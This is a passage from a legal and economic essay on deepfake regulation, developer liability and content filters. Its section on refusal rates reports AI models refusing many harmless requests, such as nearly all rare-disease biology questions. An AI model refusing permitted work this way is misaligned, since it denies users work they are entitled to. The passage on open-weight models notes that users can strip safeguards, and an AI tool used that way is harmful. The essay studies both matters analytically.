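
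One of the laws, AB 2839, barred people from distributing election material with digital content that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" and that showed a candidate saying or doing something they had not. The content also had to be reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. A parallel provision covered fakes of election officials or voting equipment that could undermine confidence in the outcome. The ban began 120 days before an election, and distributors were liable only if they knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Anyone who received such content could sue for damages. Parody was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer in a prescribed format.

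The other law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to remove some election deepfakes, label others, and give users a way to report them.

### Why AB 2655 fell

In August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act overrode AB 2655. Section 230 generally prevents states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars the state from enforcing the law against X and Rumble and leaves their First Amendment claims undecided. California then agreed not to enforce the law against any other online service that Section 230 protects.

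This ruling was about whom the law bound, so a better trigger would not have saved AB 2655. California has appealed. In Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), the challengers also argue that the law gives platforms an incentive to remove too much, because they would have to judge what is authentic and what is damaging in political races across the country.

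### Why AB 2839 fell

Judge Mendez struck down AB 2839 on free-speech grounds later the same month. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), he first explained why strict scrutiny applied. The law singled out speech about elections. It treated speakers differently, since candidates could publish fakes of themselves with a disclaimer. It also discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one.

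The requirement of likely harm thus counted against the law, although a legislature might add one to protect harmless speech. It was also too weak for the law to qualify as a regulation of defamation or fraud. Mendez considered predictions of harm speculative, and damage to "electoral prospects" covers more than damage to reputation. Unlike fraud, AB 2839 did not require anyone to have relied on the fake. It also let almost anyone sue, not only the injured person, which invited malicious lawsuits.

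Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. The state's evidence included the January 2024 robocalls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters to stay at home. But he found that California had not shown that less restrictive measures would fail. The state's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for a government to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, in which X users add corrections to posts, and to X's chatbot Grok. That evidence showed that people use these tools, but not that corrections reach the voters who saw the fake. California lost on this point because it had the burden of proof.

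Vagueness was a separate ground for the ruling. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders may repel some voters and attract others, so a speaker cannot know in advance whether it is likely to harm the candidate. When Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris parody, the lawyer took no position. The judge also rejected the compulsory disclaimer for parody and found that no part of the law could remain in force without the rest.

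In 2002, the Supreme Court weighed the lawful applications of the "appears to be" clause against its unlawful ones. The judge did not have to do the same with this law, because a law that discriminates by viewpoint is invalid in every application. His order protects only the named plaintiffs. Another satirist could cite it, but other judges do not have to follow it.

### The same video in Minnesota

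Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit ruled against both of them without deciding whether the law is constitutional. It held that Kohls could not sue because his videos, "labeled as parodies", are not deepfakes under the statute. Franson could sue, since a reasonable person might have believed the copy she shared, but she lost because she had waited 16 months to ask for an emergency order against the law, which she had voted for.

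Judge Mendez had reached the opposite conclusion about the same video under similar wording. He held that AB 2839 covered it because ordinary people had mistaken similar videos for real ones, and because California had once said that a voter could make that mistake. His reading is questionable because the statute used a reasonable-person standard, and some people are fooled by videos that a reasonable person would not believe. The Eighth Circuit's approach is closer to defamation law, in which context can show that a statement is not meant as fact.

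A parody label protects only people who keep it attached, so a satirist can be safe while people who repost the work without the label are not. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) pointed out that the word "parody" was in his video's title but not in the video itself, and that the Minnesota statute makes no exception for labels. Users reposted the video more than 240,000 times. Kohls argued that fear of prosecution would discourage people from sharing his work, but the court wanted evidence that this had happened.

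According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), Minnesota submitted two expert declarations to argue that counter-speech is not enough to deal with deepfakes, and the trial judge threw one out because it cited sources that ChatGPT had invented.

X sued Minnesota separately in 2025. The trial court paused X's constitutional claims during Kohls's appeal but let its Section 230 claim proceed, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 the judge refused to rule for X on that claim because the company had not shown that the law could harm it. FindLaw explains that the judge thought X unlikely to spread deepfakes recklessly or to try to influence an election. The Eighth Circuit has since declined to rehear Kohls's case, and the trial court may coordinate that case with X's. Minnesota can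 enforce its law in the meantime.

In September 2026, a federal judge ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's new law on election deepfakes, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

### Which features survived

None of these rulings upholds an election-deepfake law on its merits. Minnesota's tests of realism, consent and intent remain in force only because the court found that the law didn't cover one challenger and that the other had acted too late. Courts in California rejected the likely-harm test, the right of any recipient to sue, the required disclaimer and the duties on platforms. No ruling depended on how long before the vote a law applied.

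Judge Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive. A state could punish false speech that causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. It could ban false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, which officials can easily check. Or it could limit the right to sue to candidates who have suffered harm. Resemblance matters little under any of these rules, because a text message with the wrong polling date misleads voters as effectively as a cloned voice giving the same date.

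A narrower rule would cover calls like the Biden robocalls, though a conviction would not be certain. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind them, received a $6 million federal fine, but in 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A narrower rule leaves a larger gap when, two days before the vote, someone releases a convincing fake of a candidate taking a bribe. The candidate could sue for defamation, but would not win until long after the election. The case for a resemblance rule is strongest here, and counter-speech is least likely to work in time.

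### Fakes that nobody believes

A legislature that dropped the realism test would face a different obstacle, *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The jury found that nobody could reasonably take the magazine's mock advertisement about Jerry Falwell as fact, so his libel claim failed, but it still awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award.

Falwell argued that the advertisement was so outrageous that it deserved no protection. The Court replied that "outrageousness" has no fixed meaning in political debate, so jurors would punish speech they disliked. Falwell also argued that the magazine had meant to hurt him. The Court replied that political cartoonists often mean to hurt their targets, and that public debate would have been poorer without their work.

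Under this reasoning, a state will struggle to punish an election deepfake of a politician for being offensive or malicious if no reasonable viewer would believe it. Minnesota's requirement of intent to injure a candidate could not justify a conviction on its own, so the law also needs its realism test.

*Falwell* is less helpful for satire that fools people briefly. Some jokes work because the viewer believes the first ten seconds and then realises the video is a joke. A libel court considers the whole publication, but a statute that asks whether content "falsely appears" authentic may not specify when the viewer has to decide. A ten-second excerpt of such a video may also be completely convincing.

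### If nobody can tell

Realism tests depend on someone eventually being able to establish which clips are fake. In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) consider what happens if no one can. Their "deepest fakes" cost nothing to make and are indistinguishable from genuine recordings in every respect. They argue that bans and platform duties can work only if someone can reliably identify fakes, and they expect detectors to fall behind because developers can use each new detector to improve their generators. For example, soon after researchers found that faces in deepfakes blinked abnormally, developers fixed the blinking.

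Diamantis and his co-authors are nevertheless optimistic, because courts have long dealt with evidence that is easy to fake, such as oral testimony and paintings, by letting each side challenge it and by looking at the circumstances. They expect jurors to learn to treat video the same way, and think the public can too. Like the Cato Institute, they trust society to adapt, but they do not count on forensic tools to help. Much like Judge Mendez, they prefer an alert audience to a ban.

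Their argument exposes a weakness in appearance-based triggers. A perfect fake looks authentic, but so does every genuine recording, so a court could not tell them apart by appearance and would have to ask whether the event happened.

That is often possible, however, so their doubts about bans are too strong. A candidate can testify, and witnesses or a diary may place them elsewhere. Investigators traced the Biden robocalls to Kramer without needing software to recognise a cloned voice. The technical argument is also somewhat dated, because it describes generators that developers train directly against a detector, and most current image generators do not work that way. But developers can still use detectors to improve generators, so the prediction may be right.

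The comparison with courtrooms is weakest for elections. A voter may see a clip just before voting, without the weeks a jury may have to hear both sides, and nobody cross-examines the person who posted it.

### Labels instead of bans

The European Union imposes a milder consequence. Since 2 August 2026, under Article 50 of its AI Act, anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. Developers of new systems must also, from the same date, put machine-readable marks in generated audio, images, video and text. Systems already on the market have a grace period for the marking requirement.

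The EU AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". This appearance-based trigger is broader than the American ones. It covers a fake photograph of a flooded street as well as a fake speech, at any time of year and regardless of consent, intent or harm. Someone who makes deepfakes purely as a private hobby has no duty to disclose them.

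Artists and satirists have a lighter duty. If a deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, its maker must still disclose the artificial content, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. A line in the credits might be enough for a film. Deadpan satire may not qualify, because a regulator may decide that satire which appears authentic is not "evidently" satirical. Satire that everyone recognises is unlikely to count as a deepfake at all, because it does not appear authentic.

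Wrongly requiring a label on a legitimate clip usually does less harm than wrongly banning it, because voters can still watch the clip and judge for themselves. If a court wrongly blocks the clip for the last 120 days of a campaign, the author cannot get that audience back after the vote.

Labels can themselves cause harm, though. An "AI-generated" label on a genuine recording of a politician's misconduct would give the politician an excuse. Missing labels can mislead too. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people became more likely to believe the false headlines without them. That experiment concerned news headlines, but viewers may similarly come to trust unlabelled video. A speaker who breaches Article 50 can also be fined up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

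Article 50 also asks nothing more of the maker of the labelled nude (B), who has already disclosed that it is artificial.

Satirists object that a forced label can destroy the work. Judge Mendez agreed, writing that California's disclaimer "would kill the joke". In many videos, text of the required size would have filled the screen. California offered to drop the size rule, but he held that the provision would still fail because it would then require labels on parody but not on fakes meant to deceive. He also treated any compelled disclaimer on satire as an interference with creative expression that must pass strict scrutiny. Article 50 avoids the size problem and applies to serious fakes as well as funny ones, but an American court would probably still apply strict scrutiny to a similar law. A European court would ask whether the interference was proportionate, and a discreet notice has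 a good chance of passing.

The objection is much stronger against a notice that fills the screen than against a word in the title. Kohls had put "parody" in his title before any law required it, and the label didn't ruin the joke.

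## What each trigger gives model developers reason to do

Courts see very few AI outputs, so what users can make depends mostly on how the developer trained the model and on its filters, which are separate programs that check a request or a result and can block it. A harm-based rule can give developers too little reason to build filters that prevent injuries, while an appearance-based rule can push them to build filters that block far more than the law forbids.

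### Damages after harm, or rules beforehand

Much of the economic theory on this choice comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Under liability, a company pays damages after it has hurt someone. Under regulation, the state sets requirements in advance and can penalise a company that ignores them even if nobody gets hurt. He identified four factors that decide which works better:

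- Knowledge: liability has the advantage if the company understands the risk better than the state does, because the company can then choose its own precautions.
- Ability to pay: a company with $1 million has little more to fear from a $50 million claim than from a $1 million one, so large harms favour regulation.
- Chance of a suit: a company that victims are unlikely to sue has little reason to be careful, which also favours regulation.
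- Administrative cost: courts deal only with cases in which something went wrong, while a regulator may have to check everyone.

For AI developers, some of these factors favor liability and others favor regulation. A developer knows its model better than any official does, and liability would cost little to administer because most outputs hurt nobody. But victims often cannot trace an injury to a model, and many small companies that sell image apps could not pay a large award. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that either liability or regulation can be the better method, and that using both is generally best.

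Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, extended the comparison to criminal law, injunctions and taxes, and sorted them partly by when the law intervenes. The state can penalise an act whether or not it does harm, for example by fining a hotel for operating without sprinklers, or it can impose a penalty only after harm occurs, for example after a fire. Rules with appearance-based or identity-and-consent triggers are of the first kind.

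In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) uses an example to show why penalties for acts can deter people with little money. Someone gains 50 from an act that has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society would prefer that he not do it. If he pays only when harm occurs, he needs at least 500 in assets to be deterred, because a 10% chance of losing 500 cancels out the gain of 50. If he has to pay 100 every time he commits the act, he needs only 50.

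Sanctions for acts have the disadvantage of punishing more people than sanctions for harm. Garoupa and Obidzinski found this in *The Scope of Punishment*, using a simple model in which both kinds of sanction deter equally well. In Shavell's example, everyone who commits the act is penalized, although only one in ten causes harm. This is tolerable for missing sprinklers but harder to accept for speech, because some of the people punished without having hurt anyone had a good reason to speak.

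Shavell also observes that regulators tend to require things they can easily check. For example, they require hotels to have sprinklers but do not usually regulate how much wood hotels keep in the basement. Similarly, an inspector can easily check whether a developer has a filter, but not whether the filter can distinguish satire from fraud.

### A filter that prevents harm but loses money

Liability can give developers only a weak incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a model causes 1,000 injuries a year, each doing $20,000 of harm, and 2% of them lead to a paid claim for that amount. A filter that prevented 90% of the injuries would cost the developer $2 million a year but save it only about $360,000 in claims.

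| Each year | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harm to victims | $20 million | $2 million |
| Paid claims | 20 | 2 |
| Cost of claims to the developer | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of the filter | $0 | $2 million |
| Developer's total cost | $400,000 | $2.04 million |

The filter would prevent $18 million of harm for $2 million, so society would gain from it. But it would save the developer only $360,000, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it. The filter pays for itself only if at least about 11% of injuries lead to a paid claim, since 11% of $18 million is about $2 million. Nobody knows the real rate for AI outputs, but the trouble claimants have had proving fault and loss suggests that it is low.

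One solution is to make the developer pay more for each successful claim. An encyclopedia entry on FindLaw gives the standard formula, which divides the harm by the probability of catching the offender. If the harm is $1,000 and the probability is 25%, the fine should be $4,000. In the invented example, each successful claimant would receive $1 million, so twenty claims would cost the developer $20 million, the full harm.

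American courts would probably not allow this through punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and this award would be 49 times the compensation. Large awards also fail to deter small companies. A developer with only $3 million would lose everything in claims if it had no filter. If it bought the filter for $2 million, two claims of $1 million each would still bankrupt it, so it would have no financial reason to buy one.

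A fixed fine for lacking the filter works better here. If the fine is $2 million a year, a developer without the filter pays $2.4 million in fines and claims, while one with the filter pays $2.04 million. The developer will therefore buy the filter, even if it has only $3 million and hardly any victims sue. Any fine above $1.64 million is enough if inspectors find every violation, but the fine has to be twice as high if they find only half.

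A fine for lacking a filter also makes developers buy filters that aren't worth their cost. If this one prevented only 5% of injuries, the developer would still spend $2 million on it to avoid the fine, even though it would prevent just $1 million of harm. The legislature therefore has to know in advance that the filter works well enough to justify its cost, which is something developers know and governments often don't.

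An identity-and-consent rule with fixed damages can also make the filter worth buying. The DEFIANCE bill would let victims claim $150,000 from the people who make and share sexual deepfakes. If a law let victims claim the same sum from the developer, twenty claims would cost $3 million and the filter would save $2.7 million, more than it costs. More victims would probably sue, too, because they would not have to prove their losses. But this incentive protects only the people an output depicts.

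### A filter that blocks mostly lawful requests

Penalties that depend on appearance can cause the opposite problem. In a second invented example, users send a model 100 million requests, and 1 in 10,000 asks for something prohibited. A filter catches 99% of the prohibited requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others.

The filter stops 9,900 of the 10,000 prohibited requests, but it also blocks 0.5% of the remaining 99,990,000, which is about 500,000 lawful requests. About 98% of the requests it blocks are lawful, even though it rarely makes a mistake, because lawful requests far outnumber prohibited ones.

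A filter that wrongly refuses some requests may still be worth having. If the prohibited output is a sexual image of a real child, most people would accept fifty wrong refusals to prevent one such image, especially if users can rephrase their requests. The case is weaker if the output is merely tasteless. The errors also affect some users more than others. A nurse preparing a lesson on sexual health, or a satirist who works with politicians' faces, might be refused every day, while most people never notice the filter.

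A developer may tighten the filter well beyond the point where this trade makes sense. Suppose a stricter setting would catch 99.9% of prohibited requests but wrongly block 2% of the others. It would stop 90 more prohibited outputs and block about 1.5 million more lawful ones. If the developer faces a $10,000 penalty for each prohibited output and loses 10 cents of business for each wrong refusal, the change saves $900,000 in penalties and costs $150,000 in lost business. The developer will choose the stricter setting because users bear most of the harm from wrong refusals.

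Under a harm-based rule, the same developer might face a claim for only a few of those 90 outputs, so it would have less reason to tighten the filter. Harm-based liability can still cause crude blocking when a particular person complains. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false statement that he had been to prison for bribery. Blocking the name prevents that false statement, but also prevents accurate answers about Hood and everyone else with the same name.

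### How often models refuse harmless requests

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of image generators, though it is now somewhat old. It tested five systems on 1,800 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as one for a tutorial on blowing up buildings in the game Minecraft. It also included harmful counterparts to nearly all of these prompts. A response to a harmful prompt counted as safe if the system refused or produced a harmless image.

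| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, through OpenAI's developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

These refusal rates don't reflect ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that were likely to cause wrong refusals and discarded those that another model readily accepted. The comparison between systems is more informative. The researchers found a strong correlation between safety and over-refusal and called the trade-off fundamental, but their results suggest that it depends partly on the quality of the system. DALL-E 3, when used through the developer interface, refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and also handled harmful ones better. The gap between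 the two versions of DALL-E 3 seems to be more a result of how OpenAI set its filters, which the researchers suspect it made stricter for the general public.

Some of the refusals seem to depend on the prompt's wording rather than on what the picture would show. Two of the systems tended to refuse harmless prompts about crime more often than harmful ones. For example, a prompt for a video-game scene about heroin-smuggling routes was refused, while one for a realistic scene of smugglers planning such routes was accepted.

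Newer image models still differ widely in how often they return no image. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 failed on 44% of the prompts about race, including neutral ones such as a request to show the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for interactive fiction, reports that GPT Image 2 also wrongly refused a request, in this case to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

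The highest recent refusal rates come from text models, on questions about biology and computer security. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions about rare diseases, while three other models refused none. An older model answered in none of the study's 1,945 refusals, although Anthropic's documentation said it would in such cases. *RefusalBench* (2026) had only twelve harmless biology prompts, each repeated five times. On these, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Mistral Large 3 refused less than 1% of the full set, which also included riskier prompts.

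Models refuse far less often on other topics. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Google on ordinary medical questions in nine languages, and none refused more than 0.5% of them.

Irrelevant details can also change whether a model refuses. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the requests containing a string of forty digits, but it refused 44% when the same digits were separated by spaces. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attaching a blank image raised one Google model's refusals of harmless requests from 4.5% to 15.6%. Its refusals of harmful requests also rose, from 76.9% to 92.5%, so the image made the model more cautious in general but no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

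The refusals in biology and security stem from developers' worries about weapons and hacking, not from laws on obscenity or deepfakes. A developer that fears a missed case much more than a wrong refusal will refuse many harmless requests. Developers can also reduce these errors. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which asks models to simulate environments in text, Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and its successor, Fable 5.1, refused 41%. Programmers and biologists are valuable customers who complain when a tool stops working. Satirists are fewer and spend less, so developers have a weaker commercial reason to fix errors that affect them.

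### What developers' own policies prohibit

Developers can forbid more than a legislature can, because the First Amendment does not restrict private companies. For sexual content, they mostly use appearance-based rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit CSAM whether or not AI generated any part of it, so the image of the nonexistent child (A) breaks them even though it has no identifiable victim. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) notes that Google prohibits using its generative tools for "sexually explicit content". Google allows exceptions for educational, scientific and artistic purposes. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bans sexually explicit content in general, including stories about invented adults, though much of this content is lawful for adults in the United States.

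A broad ban on sexual images also covers the labelled nude (B) if it is explicit, without requiring the developer to find out whether anyone consented. This is a large practical advantage because software can recognise nudity but not consent.

Outside sexual content, the rules more often concern real people. OpenAI's 2025 policies prohibit using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse viewers about what is authentic. This adds a deception requirement to the identity-and-consent trigger, so a clearly labelled parody (D) should be allowed.

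A developer may replace a question about consent with a simpler one about appearance. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, it restricted uploads of images with a photorealistic person and all uploads of video, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*. It did so partly because people might use someone's likeness without consent, but the restriction also affected users who wanted to upload pictures of themselves. *Sora 2*, the web version of the card, describes software that scans video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts for sexual and violent content.

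OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a safety document from April 2026, reports a shift from "taxonomy-matching", or checking outputs against a list of categories, to "outcome-based evaluation of real harmful-output risk". This shift is in how the company tests its safeguards, and does not mean that it waits for someone to be hurt. *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, from September 2026, still describes tests with prompts designed to break the company's policies on subjects such as violence and sex, with additional tests concerning minors. The trigger remains mostly appearance-based, though evaluators who consider likely harm may allow more harmless pictures that fit a forbidden category.

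A content policy does little about the false claim of a fraud conviction (C). The developer has to make the model more accurate or have it check a reliable source.

### Suing the developer over a defective design

*Deepfake Liability* proposes to strengthen developers' incentives through existing American tort law by having courts treat an image generator without safeguards as a defective product. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky argue that it is difficult to sue the users who make sexual deepfakes or the platforms that host them, while developers earn money from the tools and can change them at the lowest cost.

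Under the usual test for a design defect, a product is defective if it lacks a safety measure that would have been worth its cost. A model without the filter in the first invented example would easily count as defective, because the filter prevents $18 million of harm for $2 million. The court would compare the filter's cost with all the harm it prevents, not just with the claims the developer expects to pay.

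Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues describe two features of a safe design for tools that make sexual images. The images should be traceable, with a hidden watermark or other data that identifies the user who made them. The tool should also not produce sexual images of identifiable people, which a developer could achieve by accepting only text prompts for sexual content and refusing uploaded photographs. A company that follows these standards would not be liable even if someone still managed to make a harmful deepfake.

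The victim would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care. The article argues that the developer did, because everyone in the industry now knows what these tools do to women and girls. It compares a developer to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and is liable when a child fires it. If the victim won, she could claim compensation or the developer's unjust profits. A court could count only the money the developer saved by leaving out the safety filter as unjust profits. In the invented example this is $2 million a year, so one successful plaintiff could remove the financial reason for not buying the filter. Counting all the profits from the unsafe product would be a far harsher penalty.

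The proposal faces several legal objections, some of which the article itself raises:

- American courts disagree about whether software is a product. A federal court in Florida treated the chatbot app Character.AI as one in 2025, at least for claims about defects in the app.
- The developer can argue that the user, not the company, caused the injury. The playground comparison is a partial answer, but a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate knows what he is doing in a way that a small child with a gun does not.
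- Product liability rarely covers emotional harm without a physical injury. The article replies that courts adopted this limit to avoid an endless number of claimants, whereas a deepfake has one obvious victim.
- A duty to restrict what a tool can depict may violate the First Amendment, and the article concedes that the theory probably does not work for political deepfakes such as the parody (D), since nobody in particular suffers the harm to democracy.

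The proposed standards also leave gaps. The article says that a sexual image should be traceable, should not show an identifiable person, "or possibly both". If traceability alone were enough, a developer could allow nudes of real women as long as each carried a watermark. A victim could then identify the maker, but the maker might be a teenager with no money, which is the problem the proposal was meant to solve. Refusing uploaded images protects private individuals well because a model cannot reproduce their likeness without one. It protects celebrities less because a model may be able to depict them from a name alone.

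Traceability also burdens lawful users. If every realistic image of a real person can be traced to an account, someone who mocks a powerful official has to trust the developer not to reveal their name. The article accepts that tracing may discourage creative work, and would limit tracing to images of real people. But most political satire is about real people, so a legislature that wanted to protect it would have to limit tracing to sexual images.

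The proposal creates better incentives than ordinary harm-based liability because a court examines the design and can order the developer to give up what it saved. But someone still has to be injured, find out which model made the image, and sue. The proposal would probably affect large companies most, and they already restrict sexual images of real people. Sellers of "nudify" apps, which alter photographs to make people appear naked, are the more urgent problem, and many are small, foreign or hard to find.

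### What Section 230 does to these incentives

Section 230 protects an online service from liability only for information that "another information content provider" supplied, meaning anyone else responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. When a chatbot invents a fraud conviction (C), nobody else supplied that information, so the developer has a weak claim to immunity. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond what the law protects.

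A developer has a better argument if the user supplied most of the content. For example, if someone uploads a photograph, describes the nude he wants, and uses a general-purpose tool to make it, the developer could say that it merely provided a neutral tool. That argument is still not very convincing, because the model generated the body, which is the harmful part. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues maintain that Section 230 does not protect developers, although a footnote in their article lists the statute among the main challenges in suing over open-source models. American courts have not settled the question.

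Uncertainty about whether Section 230 applies also reduces the incentive to buy the filter. If the developer in the first invented example thinks there is a 50% chance that Section 230 will defeat every claim, its expected liability falls from $400,000 to $200,000, and the filter saves it only $180,000. The filter would then be worth buying only if more than 22% of injuries led to a claim that would succeed without the immunity.

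Section 230 also generally protects platforms from being sued for hosting deepfakes, although much of the injury happens when people share them and platforms are best able to limit that harm. A company that runs both a generator and a social network, as the owner of Grok and X does, may be liable for making an image but not for spreading it.

The immunity does not apply to federal criminal law, so a developer or platform that knowingly distributes CSAM can be prosecuted, while a person with a civil claim under state law may be unable to sue. This makes the federal appearance-based rules a stronger threat than most harm-based ones, especially for platforms.

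### When the developer releases the weights

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they generate. Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open-weight model, refused almost nothing in the *OVERT* test. The researchers had to switch on a separate safety checker to get any refusals, and someone running the model at home can leave it off.

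This weakens harm-based liability. Victims are less likely to find out which model made an image, so fewer can sue the developer. The filter is also worth less because it prevents fewer injuries. Suppose 60% of the injuries in the first invented example come from copies whose users have removed the filter. The filter then prevents 90% of the remaining 40%, or $7.2 million of harm instead of $18 million. At a 2% claim rate, it saves the developer only $144,000, and it pays for itself only if at least 28% of injuries lead to a paid claim.

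A fine for releasing a model without a filter would make the developer include one, but users could remove it. A more lasting safeguard is to leave sexual images out of the training data, so that the model is worse at producing them. Users can sometimes restore the ability by training the model further, though this takes more work than deleting a filter.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest holding the person who removes a safeguard liable instead of the developer, and treating a developer as having met its duty of care if its licence forbids removal. Both ideas would let careful developers keep releasing open models, but neither helps a victim much when whoever removed the safeguard is anonymous. They add that removing safeguards takes some skill, which will discourage casual users. But once someone with that skill posts a modified copy, casual users only have to download it.

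## Rules that apply to the model or tool instead of the output

Legislatures have begun to ban some of the tools that make abusive images, so that authorities can act before anyone has made a particular image. A model is a file of numbers that depicts nobody and harms nobody until someone runs it, so a rule about the model has to describe it by what it can produce or what its maker wanted it to produce. Drafters still have to choose an appearance-based or harm-based trigger for those outputs.

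### The two European bans

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which lists prohibited AI practices. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The other covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as defined in a 2011 EU directive.

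The ban on intimate images depends on who is shown and whether they consented. The ban on CSAM depends largely on appearance, because the 2011 definition includes sexual material showing a person who appears to be a child, and realistic images of children who may not exist. A system that produces the image of the nonexistent child (A) can therefore fall under the CSAM ban, and one that produces the labelled nude (B) can fall under the intimate-image ban. Neither ban covers a chatbot that invents a fraud conviction (C) or a voice cloner used for an ordinary political parody (D).

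A tool can be illegal even where its output is legal. The 2011 directive lets member states allow people to make realistic images of invented children purely for private use, if there is no risk of the images spreading and no other CSAM was used to make them. The new ban has no matching exception, so a company may not sell a tool for making such images even in a state that allows people to make them.

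Consent is harder to handle in a tool than in a single image. A court judging one picture can ask the person shown whether they consented, but a provider has to design the system before it knows whose photographs users will upload. The EU expects a system meant for making intimate images to include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. Most companies will probably find it cheaper to refuse all realistic nudity, even of people who consented.

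### When a provider breaks the bans

A provider breaks either ban by putting a system on the EU market, or into service, in one of two situations. The first is when the system's intended purpose is to generate the prohibited material, as is clearly the case for an app that advertises "undress anyone".

The second situation concerns systems with other purposes. The system's design, training or features must make the prohibited output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and users must be able to get that output without significant technical modification. The system must also lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the output and to correct misuse that the provider has observed or heard about.

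Suppose a company sells a photo editor that changes people's clothes. If users can regularly get a nude by asking for "no clothes", the result is foreseeable and reproducible, and the company needs safeguards. If one user gets a nude once, through a glitch that nobody can repeat, the company has probably not broken the ban. The company also doesn't have to make the model incapable of drawing nudes, since the ban is not meant to stop providers from developing that capability.

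An inspector can test the image editor on a consenting colleague's photograph, and nobody has to show that the editor harmed anyone or even that a customer made a nude with it. This makes the rule much easier to enforce than a damages claim.

### "Realistic", "identifiable" and "adequate"

The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Such guidelines do not bind courts. The fullest explanation in the law itself is in the recitals, the paragraphs that come before a regulation's articles and give the reasons for it.

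A depiction is realistic if it shows the person's face, voice or body "in a credible real-life manner". The setting does not have to be believable, and the body does not have to match the person's real one, so a convincing nude of a politician standing on the moon would count. A cartoon or a physically impossible body would not. The test does not depend on whether anyone is deceived, so labelling the depiction "AI" makes no difference. Adding a caption might let the maker of the labelled nude (B) escape the American TAKE IT DOWN Act, but in Europe it does not protect the company that supplied the tool.

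The recitals also narrow which pictures the ban covers. They define intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. A realistic picture of someone in underwear falls outside the ban if it reveals none of these and shows no sexual activity. Editing an existing nude is also allowed if the edit, such as replacing only the background, does not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown.

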